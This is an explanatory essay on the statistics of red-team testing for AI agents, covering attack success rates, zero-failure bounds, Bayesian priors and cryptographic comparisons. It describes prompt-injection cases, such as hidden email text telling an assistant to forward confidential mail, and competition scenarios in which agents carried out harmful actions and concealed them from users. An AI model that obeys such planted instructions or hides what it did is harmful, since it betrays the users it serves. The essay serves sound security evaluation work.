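# Estimating very small attack success probabilities from finite red-team samples

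## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks on a system that succeed. It has become the usual measure of security for AI agents, which are language models that read email, browse the web, write code and act on a user's behalf. The attack is most often prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in content the agent processes, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, so that the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Developers, government institutes and academic groups use red teams, people or programs that play the attacker, to try such attacks before real attackers do. The best-defended agents now withstand nearly all of these attempts, and published rates are often below one percent and sometimes zero. Working out how much safety such a rate implies takes statistics, starting with what the red team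 counted.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of prompt injection in which a user asks an assistant to go through recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but contains an instruction, in white text the user cannot see, to forward every email with the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it sends out those emails while the user is still waiting for the drafts. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, written by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the weakness to the architecture of current agents, in which the model receives the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as a single input, with no clear line between them.

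### How counts become a percentage

A red team works in scenarios, each a test environment with an ordinary task for the agent and a goal for the attacker. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a simple one. The agent can send and retrieve email, and the user has mentioned a passport or social security number earlier in the conversation. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the number to the attacker's address and fails if it only summarises the email.

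An attempt is one run of one attack in a scenario. A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a person, another language model, or a short program that checks, for example, whether a forbidden email was sent. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so 3 successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 0.3%.

An attack success rate depends on which attempts are counted. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. After removing exact duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2% (own calculation). But participants could see the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attempt for grading, and they submitted only 67,634. The same successes are 12.8% of submissions (own calculation).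 Both rates are valid, but they use different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives rates between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In 32 of that competition's 41 scenarios, an attack also counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. A program checked for the action, and a language model checked for the concealment. An agent that did the damage and then told the user about it counted as a successful defence. A success rate can also be too high, because a model sometimes produces the output an attacker wants without being attacked. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long inputs, includes control runs with no injection, and in two of its settings the model still met the attacker's goal in 2% and 3% of cases. In such a setting, a measured rate of 2% would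 not be evidence that an attack works.

### The attacks are part of the measurement

An agent has an attack success rate only relative to some process that produces the attacks and scenarios it is tested on. This process, whether known or only implied, is the attack distribution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to comply with a forbidden request. The paper treats a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a definite value only once someone specifies the criterion for success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the method and resources.

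Two teams can therefore get very different rates from the same agent without either making a mistake. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 560 tasks. One tool broke 68.75% of the tasks and the other 33.39%. The more successful tool also collected more working attacks, 7,132 against 4,282, but the model the researchers retrained on this larger collection was easier to hijack. At worst, new attacks broke 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the model retrained on the smaller collection. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness, though the pattern held in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to the tools rewording a few tricks that worked. Thousands of recorded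 successes may amount to a handful of different attacks, and removing exact duplicates, as the competition's organisers did, will not catch rewordings.

The attack distribution can also change while the agent stays the same. In one test environment, the best existing attack against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 11%. NIST staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks specifically for that model, and the rate rose to 81% on held-out tasks. In the public competition, the attack distribution was whatever 464 people of unequal skill chose to try, with a few of them contributing a disproportionate share.

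### Three quantities behind one percentage

Suppose that only three attacks on an agent exist. Attack A never works, attack B works with probability 0.01, and attack C works with probability 0.8. The red team has a tool that generates attacks at random. In 10,000 attempts, it produces on average 9,000 instances of A, 999 of B and one of C. At least three different numbers could be called "the" success probability (all figures for this system are own calculations).

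| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success probability over the attack distribution | p | 0.0011 |
| Probability of at least one success within k attempts, here k = 100 | S(k) | 0.10 |
| Success probability of the best attack anyone could find | p_max | 0.8 |

The average p weights each attack by how often the tool produces it, so p = 0.9 × 0 + 0.0999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00108, or about 1 in 930. Dividing successes by attempts estimates this average. If each attempt is an independent draw from the tool, all k attempts miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 10% for a hundred attempts. An attacker who already knows attack C can use it directly and succeed four times out of five, about 740 times the average rate.

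In 1,000 attempts, the red team can expect about one success, most likely from B, and nine times out of ten it will never run C. If the developer then blocks C completely, the best remaining attack works with probability 0.01 instead of 0.8, but p falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, a change too small to detect with a sample of ordinary size. If the tool instead started producing C half the time, the measured rate would rise above 40% even though the agent hadn't changed.

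Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that confuses p with S(k). A new jailbreak method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31, but the higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the lower one came from a single response. With 392 tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time will yield at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. In their own experiments, they varied the randomness of a model's output and found that the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 over most of the range, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those prompts.

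S(k) also depends on how the attacker spends the attempts. In the invented system, an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it a hundred times succeeds with probability 0.06 instead of 0.10, because nine times out of ten the pick is A, and repeating A is useless. Real scenarios differ in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 therefore contains two rates side by side, the share of attempts that succeeded and the scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios broken at least once. With 200 attempts per scenario, the agent in its reasoning mode and no additional safeguards, the results were:

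- in coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded and 13 of 40 scenarios broke;
- in computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded and 1 of 14 scenarios broke.

The attempt-level rates for coding and computer use are almost identical. In computer use, however, all of the roughly 15 successes occurred in one of the fourteen scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded (own calculation). An average therefore reveals little about where an agent is weak. The two rates also can't be used to rank coding against computer use, because Anthropic trained the two attackers differently.

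A red team can only bound p_max from below. If the best attack it found works 30% of the time, p_max is at least about 0.3. The sample gives no upper bound, and an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, looks for the attacks that the sample missed.

### Why small rates matter at scale

Whether a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is reassuring depends on the number of exposures, the occasions on which an agent encounters an injected instruction. The expected number of compromises is exposures times rate, so a million exposures at 1 in 10,000 give 100 compromised agents or sessions. Exposures can take the attacker little effort because, as Anthropic points out, a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. In an earlier test of its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured a rate of 1.4% against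 an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and said that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The 1.4% covers only attacks that the model encountered, and the exposures in the multiplication should likewise include only encounters with an injection, not every page an agent opens.

The multiplication gives the right expected number of successes even if the exposures are not independent, but it doesn't show how widely the actual number could vary. If each of a million exposures has its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the total will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. Suppose instead that one injection in 10,000 works on every agent, the rest work on none, and a single injection reaches all million agents. The attack will then almost always fail on every agent and very occasionally succeed on all of them. The expected number is 100 in both cases (own calculation),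 but an insurer would want to know which case applies.

The result also depends on which of the three quantities is used as the rate. If attackers planted injections in the same proportions as the red team's tool, a million exposures of the invented system would produce about 1,080 compromises. If one attacker has found attack C and plants only that, the number is 800,000. Compromises also differ in how much harm they do. NIST reports an average success rate of 57% over five attacker goals, which range from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files for ransom; when the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. Estimating damage therefore requires a separate multiplication for each goal.

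### Estimate, bound and proof

An estimate is the best single guess that a sample supports. Three successes in 1,000 attempts give an estimate of 0.3% for p, but another red team drawing 1,000 attempts from the same attack distribution might easily see one success or six.

A confidence bound accounts for that luck. After three successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the upper 95% bound on p is just under 0.8% (own calculation). If p were higher, three or fewer successes would occur less than one time in twenty. When no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero, but the bound is still about 3/n for n attempts. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a bound at or above the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. The bound applies to p and does not limit the success rate of each individual attack. A thousand attempts against the invented system would usually give a correct bound below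 0.5%, even though attack C works four times out of five.

A report also has to specify which scenarios a bound is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Similarly, a red team that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios can learn a good deal about those scenarios but rather little about ones it didn't test.

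A proof shows from stated assumptions, without any sample, that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. For example, if an agent's software gives it no way to send anything out, and the software works as assumed, then no hidden instruction can make the agent forward confidential emails. Testing can prove only that a working attack exists, and one success is enough to prove it. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants in the public competition found at least one successful attack against every model, including the model with an average attack success rate of 0.5%.

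The distinction is easiest to miss when the count is zero. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder covered the result in a report titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model's successor did similarly well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, so the good result was not a fluke of one release. But zero in 129 is an estimate. With some assumptions about the attempts, it also supports a bound on how often attacks of the tested kind succeed. It can't establish that prompt injection is solved, because that claim also covers every attack that anyone might still invent.

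## What can be concluded when no attack in the sample succeeds?

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the estimated success rate is zero. That estimate is not very informative alone, because 300 attempts would also produce no successes about three times out of four if each had a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The result can still rule out high success probabilities. The zero-failure bound is the probability above which it rules them out, where "failure" means a failure of the defence, or a successful attack.

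### Deriving the bound

With p again the average success probability over the attack distribution, n independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 attempts, this gives (own calculations):

| True p | Probability that all 300 attempts miss |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A clean record is strong evidence against a p of 2% and practically no evidence against 0.01%. The usual convention puts the cut at the p for which a clean record has a probability of 5%:

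(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the 300th root of 0.05 is 0.99006, so the bound is 1 − 0.99006 = 0.00994. The red team can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1 in 100.

Taking logarithms of the first equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 300 attempts it gives 1%, while the first equation gives 0.994%.

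The shortcut slightly overestimates the exact bound, by 7.8% at n = 20 and just over 2% at n = 80. These figures come from Browne, who, like Eddings, wrote a letter (Browne and Eddings, 2002) about *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002). Browne's letter also printed the exact formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, a mistake that Winkler et al. corrected in their reply. For 300 attempts, it would have changed the bound from 0.99% to 0.017% (own calculation).

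For other confidence levels, only the number on the right-hand side changes. For 99% confidence it is 0.01, and since ln 0.01 is −4.605, the bound becomes about 4.6/n. After 300 attempts with no success, the exact bound is 1.52%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because it adapts easily to other confidence levels. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about one and a half times as many attempts for the same bound, whereas lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many.

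### What 95% confidence promises

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, which gives an upper bound below the true success probability p in at most 5% of tests. The actual error rate depends on p. If p is 1%, the bound is too low only when all 300 attempts fail, which happens 4.9% of the time. If p is 0.5%, the bound is never too low, because the lowest bound the procedure can give is 0.994%.

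The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound across all results, not the chance that the bound from a particular clean result is correct. Suppose a developer makes 300 attempts on each of 1,000 agents, all with a p of 2%. About two agents will withstand every attempt, and for both of them the claim "at most 0.994%" is false. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, since only about 17 of the 1,000 bounds are wrong and 50 would be allowed (own calculations). But every bound based on a clean result is wrong. Saying that p is below 1% with 95% probability requires an assumption about how common each value of p is among agents.

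Eddings suggests a reading of the 95% bound that needs neither repeated tests nor such an assumption. A clean record would be certain if p were zero, and the bound is the highest p at which a clean record is at least one-twentieth as probable as it would be then. He would prefer to publish the whole curve (1 − p)^n so that readers can choose their own cutoff.

The bound is also a poor best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 0.4/n as an estimate after zero events, which is 0.13% for 300 attempts. They warn that combining several rule-of-three bounds in one calculation makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

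The upper bound 3/n is sometimes the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a blood-screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, it was about 5%. The upper bound therefore made a real illness look less likely. A security team would make the same mistake if it used 3/n as an injection detector's false-alarm rate and then discounted the detector's first alarm.

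### A rule from medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before red teams did. In 1981, Louis wrote about confidence intervals for samples with no observed successes, but medical authors usually credit the rule of three to *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. The article's examples include a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality.

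For example, an established contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then covered 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If both agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time (own calculation). Similarly, if attacks on the old version of an AI agent succeed 0.5% of the time, 300 failed attempts against the new version don't show an improvement, since 300 attempts against the old version would also all fail more than one time in five.

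Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery at a time when surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or no complications at all. For published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such study.

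Researchers also use the rule in reverse to choose a sample size. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study with 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the planners expected about 16 cases from other causes in a group that size, so they added a comparison group. A red team that plans on seeing no successful attacks faces a similar difficulty. To claim a p of at most 0.1%, it needs 3,000 attempts without a success, but an agent with half that p, 0.05%, will get through all 3,000 only 22% of the time (own calculation).

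### Error bars that vanish at zero

Many evaluations of language models calculate error bars with the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem. The 95% interval is the measured success rate r plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). When no attack succeeds, r is zero, so the interval has zero width for any sample size n. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned clinical researchers that the common approximate methods can't be applied when no adverse events occur.

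The formula is hardly better when only a few attacks succeed. For one success in 300 attempts, it gives an interval from −0.32% to 0.99%. The lower end is impossible for a probability, and the upper end is about the same as the exact upper bound for zero successes. With 300 attempts, the lower end stays negative until the fourth success (own calculations). The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the recorded results, also fails when no attack succeeds, because every redrawn sample then contains only failed attacks.

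Clopper and Pearson published an exact alternative in 1934. The upper end of their 95% interval is the p at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the p at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. A red team that cares only about the upper side can put the whole 5% there, and for zero successes this gives the zero-failure bound again. The results for 300 attempts are as follows (own calculations):

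| Successes in 300 | Estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 0.008% to 1.84% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 0.08% to 2.39% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

A single success raises the one-sided bound by more than half. It also shows that p is not zero, although the lower end of the interval is still below 1 in 10,000. Authors sometimes confuse the last two columns. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, for example, gives 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided interval, but the correct value is about 3.7/n.

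In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly the normal approximation performs on small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each with a known true success rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a 1927 approximation that performs much better, or a simple Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide in practice.

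That last piece of advice is doubtful for a security claim. The true rates in the main simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%, the range that matters here. An interval that contains the truth 95% of the time on average may do so less often in that range. After 0 successes in 300 attempts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%. An agent with a p of 0.9% would produce no successes in 300 attempts 6.6% of the time, and the Wilson bound would be too low each time (own calculations). Clopper-Pearson bounds are wide because they guarantee at least 95% coverage at every p, and someone relying on an agent's security will probably want that guarantee.

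### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives a posterior, which describes what that person should believe afterwards. Unlike a confidence bound, a posterior can support the statement "p is below 1% with 95% probability", for anyone who accepts the prior.

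The usual priors for a success probability are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and Winkler and colleagues suggest thinking of it as equivalent to having seen a successes in a + b earlier trials. After n attempts without a success, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n attempts with no successes, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For 300 attempts this is 0.990%, almost the same as the confidence bound. The posterior mean, which is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds, is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33%. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of success after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that anyone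 who understood why the sun rises would have far better grounds for confidence than the count of past sunrises.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge of p. It corresponds to half a success in one earlier trial. After 300 attempts with no success, its posterior has a mean of 0.17% and a 95% point of 0.64%, the latter about a third lower than with the uniform prior (own calculations). The two priors would give nearly the same answer if the data contained many successes and many failures, but here the only success in the calculation is the imagined fraction that the prior adds.

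Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral in this situation. They also point out that both standard priors put half their weight on values of p above 50%, which nobody believes about a contrast agent (or about a well-defended AI agent). They prefer a prior based on what is known. For the new contrast agent, they chose one whose mean equals the old agent's risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

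Much of that reduction comes from the prior, whose 95% point was already below the rule-of-three bound before any patient was observed. The fitted distribution, Beta(0.042, 27.96), also puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million (own calculation). The two judgements used to fit it, about the mean and the 95% point, don't obviously imply so much weight on such small risks.

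### Can a prior allow for p = 0?

Some people will want to go further and give real weight to the possibility that an agent is immune, with p exactly zero. Suppose the prior puts a weight w on p = 0 and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1. After n clean attempts, the probability of immunity is w / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)). For 300 attempts (own calculations):

| Prior weight on p = 0 | Posterior weight on p = 0 | 95% upper point |
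|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 1% | 75% | 0.53% |
| 10% | 97% | 0 |
| 50% | 99.7% | 0 |

Suppose the prior puts some weight on a success probability of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly between 0 and 1. After 300 failed attacks, any weight above about 6% brings the 95% upper credible bound down to zero, so the sample seems to show that the agent can't be broken.

The result depends heavily on what the prior assumes about agents that are not immune. Spreading their attack success rates evenly from 0 to 1 puts 99% of them above 1%, and 300 attempts would expose nearly all of those. A clean sample therefore leaves 99.7% of the posterior weight on immunity. If the prior again gives immunity 50% but spreads the rest only between 0 and 1%, that weight falls to 76%, and the 95% point is 0.46% (own calculation). Both results use the same number of clean attempts, which can't establish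 which prior is right.

There is an argument for putting some prior weight on p = 0. A smooth prior, such as the uniform one, gives p = 0 a probability of exactly zero, which is also a strong assumption because no number of failed attacks could then make immunity credible. Sometimes there is a reason to expect immunity, such as software that gives the agent no way to send data out. The case for immunity then rests on that reason, and people should examine it directly instead of folding it into a number. Without such a restriction, there is little reason to expect a language model to be immune, since attackers broke all 13 models in the public competition.

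Statisticians disagree about informative priors in general. Bowyer and colleagues use only uniform priors because choosing a subjective prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. Eddings objects instead to using a probability distribution to represent ignorance, but he accepts realistic priors when someone has to make a decision. Winkler replied that someone usually has to. He wanted experimenters to publish the likelihood, commit to a prior, and show how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. A developer deciding whether to release its own agent can reasonably follow this advice. But a developer publishing a security claim has an interest in choosing a favourable prior, so the count and a bound that uses no prior are more useful to outsiders. If the prior puts weight on p = 0, trying other priors as Winkler recommended would immediately show that the conclusion depends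 on the prior.

### What the bound assumes

The formula (1 − p)^n is correct only if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. The attacks can vary in quality, as long as the red team draws a new one at random for each attempt instead of repeating a single attack 300 times.

The system must also stay fixed. Attempts made before a change to the model, settings or safeguards are evidence about a different p, so the bound doesn't apply to the new version.

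The red team has to choose n before it starts and report the result whatever it is. Suppose a team instead runs batches of 300 attempts, patching whatever got through after each batch, until one is clean, meaning no attack succeeds. If the patches leave p at 1%, each batch has a 4.9% chance of being clean, and the team has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch within 20 (own calculation). If it reports only that batch, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

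The formula also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader overlooks a successful attack, that attack is recorded as a failure, so a sample with no recorded successes may still contain some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that recorded no harm to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The same question applies to a program that checks whether an agent sent a forbidden email.

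Finally, the tested attacks must come from the population that the claim is about. More attempts with the old attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given a tighter, correct bound on that attack's success rate, but no indication of the far stronger attacks that NIST staff and their British colleagues then developed.

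## How small a probability do cryptographers ask for, and could testing show it?

Cryptographers want a limit on the success probability of every attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet. The usual limit is around 2^-128, or about 3 in 10^39. If 300 attacks on an AI agent all fail, that supports a limit of only about 1 in 100, and only for the average attack from the same source. No sample of attacks could establish the limit cryptographers want, and they don't try to establish it by sampling.

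### Advantage and negligible probability

Cryptographers define security through a game. In a common version for encryption, the attacker submits two messages of equal length. The defender encrypts one of them, chosen by coin flip, and the attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus one half. An attacker who wins 50.1% of games has an advantage of 0.001. In a stricter version, called IND-CCA2, the attacker can also have any other encrypted message decrypted before guessing. Subtracting one half serves the same purpose as the control runs in LongPIBench, where models sometimes met the attacker's goal without any injection.

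A scheme also has a security parameter λ, often roughly the key length in bits, which its designers can raise to make the scheme stronger. A probability that depends on λ is negligible if, for every polynomial q, it eventually falls below 1/q(λ) and stays there. For example, 2^-λ is negligible, and it stays below 1/λ^10 from λ = 59 onwards. But 1/λ^10 is not negligible, even though it is only 2^-70 at λ = 128 (own calculations). The definition is useful because repeating an attack a polynomial number of times multiplies its success probability by at most a polynomial, so a negligible probability stays negligible.

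The definition of "negligible" describes how a probability shrinks as λ grows, so it can't apply to a single number. An agent's attack success rate of 0.01% is neither negligible nor non-negligible in this sense, because the agent has no λ to increase.

### The targets in practice

A deployed system has one fixed key length, so cryptographers also state concrete bounds, under which an attacker who takes at most t steps has an advantage of at most ε. In the standard example, an attacker guesses a 128-bit key, and k different guesses succeed with probability k/2^128. A computer that made a million guesses a second for a century would find the key with a probability of about 1 in 10^23 (own calculation). A scheme with 128-bit security should be about as hard to break, by any method, as a 128-bit key is to guess.

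Some protocols also have a statistical error that more computing power can't increase, such as the chance that a cheating participant passes a random spot check. A common limit for this error is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. Designers accept this much larger probability because the cheater has to make each attempt against the other party and can't try billions of times in private. An attack on an AI agent falls somewhere between the two cases, because each real attempt has to reach the victim's agent, but an attacker with access to the same model can practice beforehand.

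### Covering every attacker

A bound on every attacker has to come from an argument, usually a reduction. ML-KEM, for example, is a method for agreeing on a secret key, and it is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on the presumed difficulty of recovering secret numbers from linear equations that are all slightly wrong. The proof shows how to turn any efficient attacker with a substantial advantage against ML-KEM into an efficient program for solving such equations, so if no such program exists, neither does such an attacker.

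The conclusion depends on several conditions. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), which specifies ML-KEM, describes the proof as asymptotic and set in a heuristic model. The strength of each version of ML-KEM is estimated from the best known attacks. NIST also warns that following the standard does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure. The hardness assumption can also turn out to be false. SIKE, another candidate in the competition that produced ML-KEM, had reached the fourth round when published attacks broke it, and its designers then advised against using it.

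Trust in a hardness assumption rests partly on failed attacks. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains that confidence in the 1978 McEliece encryption scheme comes mostly from its long survival, during which the computation needed for the best known attack changed only slightly. In those attacks, specialists tried to find a faster algorithm for one precisely defined problem. The security level is the calculated amount of computation that the best algorithm they found would need, and it doesn't depend on how many attempts failed. The language model inside an agent has no comparable reduction to a well-studied hard problem, so a red team that wants a number for the model has to sample.

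### What the sample would cost

The zero-failure bound is 3/n, so supporting a claim that the probability is at most p takes n = 3/p attempts without a failure. The table assumes 95% confidence, one cent per attempt and a million attempts a second (own calculations).

| Upper limit on p | Clean attempts needed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | $30 | 3 milliseconds |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | $30,000 | 3 seconds |
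| 10^-9 | 3 billion | $30 million | 50 minutes |
| 2^-40 | 3.3 × 10^12 | $33 billion | 38 days |
| 2^-128 | 10^39 | $10^37 | 3 × 10^25 years |

The assumed speed is very generous. At one attempt a second, the testing in the 2^-40 row would take about 105,000 years. If all 271,588 attempts in the public competition had failed, the upper bound on the success probability would have been about 1 in 90,000. At a cent each, $1 million buys 100 million attempts, which would give a bound of 3 × 10^-8, or about 2^-25, if they all failed. Each halving of the bound doubles the cost (own calculations).

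For a 95% chance of passing such a test, the agent's true success probability must be about 58 times lower than the claimed limit (own calculation).

Even with an unlimited budget, the last row would not amount to a cryptographic claim, because it would describe the average success probability over one attack distribution. A cryptographic claim covers the best attack that anyone can carry out with the stated resources.

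### A failure rate too small to observe

Cryptographers have had to deal with a failure rate far too small to measure. ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism. Alice publishes a key, Bob uses it to create a shared secret and a ciphertext, and Alice recovers the secret from the ciphertext. In several schemes designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM, encryption adds random errors that Alice must remove. Very occasionally the errors are too large and she recovers the wrong secret, which is called a decryption failure.

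The security proofs require a decryption failure rate of at most 2^-λ, which is 2^-128 at the lowest standard security level. This is much stricter than Alice and Bob need for ordinary use, where one failure in a trillion would hardly bother them. The limit is so low because whether decryption fails depends on Alice's secret key. An attacker who observes failures learns something about that key, and can recover it from enough of them if Alice keeps using it.

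NIST lists calculated failure rates of 2^-138.8, 2^-164.8 and 2^-174.8 for the three versions of ML-KEM. The error that Alice has to remove is a sum of many small random terms, and the designers chose the distribution of each term. A program can therefore compute how often the sum will be too large for correct decryption. Confirming even the highest of the three rates by sampling would take about 2 × 10^42 decryptions without a failure (own calculation). The PQShield (2026) evaluation of ML-KEM calls these rates "non-zero but negligible", using "negligible" to describe concrete numbers instead of a function of λ.

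The calculation assumes that the hash functions in ML-KEM behave like truly random functions, and it averages over keys and ciphertexts that honest users generate at random. An attacker can generate many ciphertexts in private and send only those with unusually large errors, so a security proof has to account for that search. This is one reason cryptographers ask for such a low average rate.

HQC, a scheme built on error-correcting codes, also has a calculated failure rate. Its decoder can always correct up to a certain number of errors, so its designers calculate an upper bound on the probability that a ciphertext contains more. Their formula treats error positions as independent, a simplification they support with theory and experiments. Experiments of feasible size can test that assumption, and the formula then gives a failure probability too small to measure directly.

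BIKE, another code-based scheme, has no such formula. Its decoder runs a set of checks on the received data, flips the bits that seem responsible for the failed checks, and repeats. Alagic and colleagues note that such decoders are difficult to analyse in closed form and that BIKE's expected failure rate is too low to compute directly. Researchers therefore simulated weaker versions with shorter blocks, which fail often enough to count, and extrapolated the declining failure rate to the full block length.

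### The error floor

This extrapolation assumes that the curve keeps falling in the same way. For codes like BIKE's, the failure rate drops rapidly at first as decoding conditions improve, in what coding theorists call the waterfall region, and then much more slowly in a region called the error floor. Simulations that stop in the waterfall region can miss the error floor.

Suppose a decoder can fail from a common cause or a rare one. The rare cause starts out much less likely but responds less to longer blocks (invented figures):

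| Increases in block length | Failures from the common cause | Failures from the rare cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-10 | 2^-60 |
| 1 | 2^-20 | 2^-62 |
| 2 | 2^-30 | 2^-64 |
| 12 | 2^-130 | 2^-84 |

A team that simulates the first three block lengths will see a straight line on a logarithmic scale and predict a failure rate of 2^-130 for the last. The true rate is about 2^-84, or 70 trillion times higher than predicted. The simulations would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because even at the third block length the rare cause accounts for only one failure in 17 billion (own calculations). Predicting an agent's failures over many attempts from its failures over a few carries the same risk.

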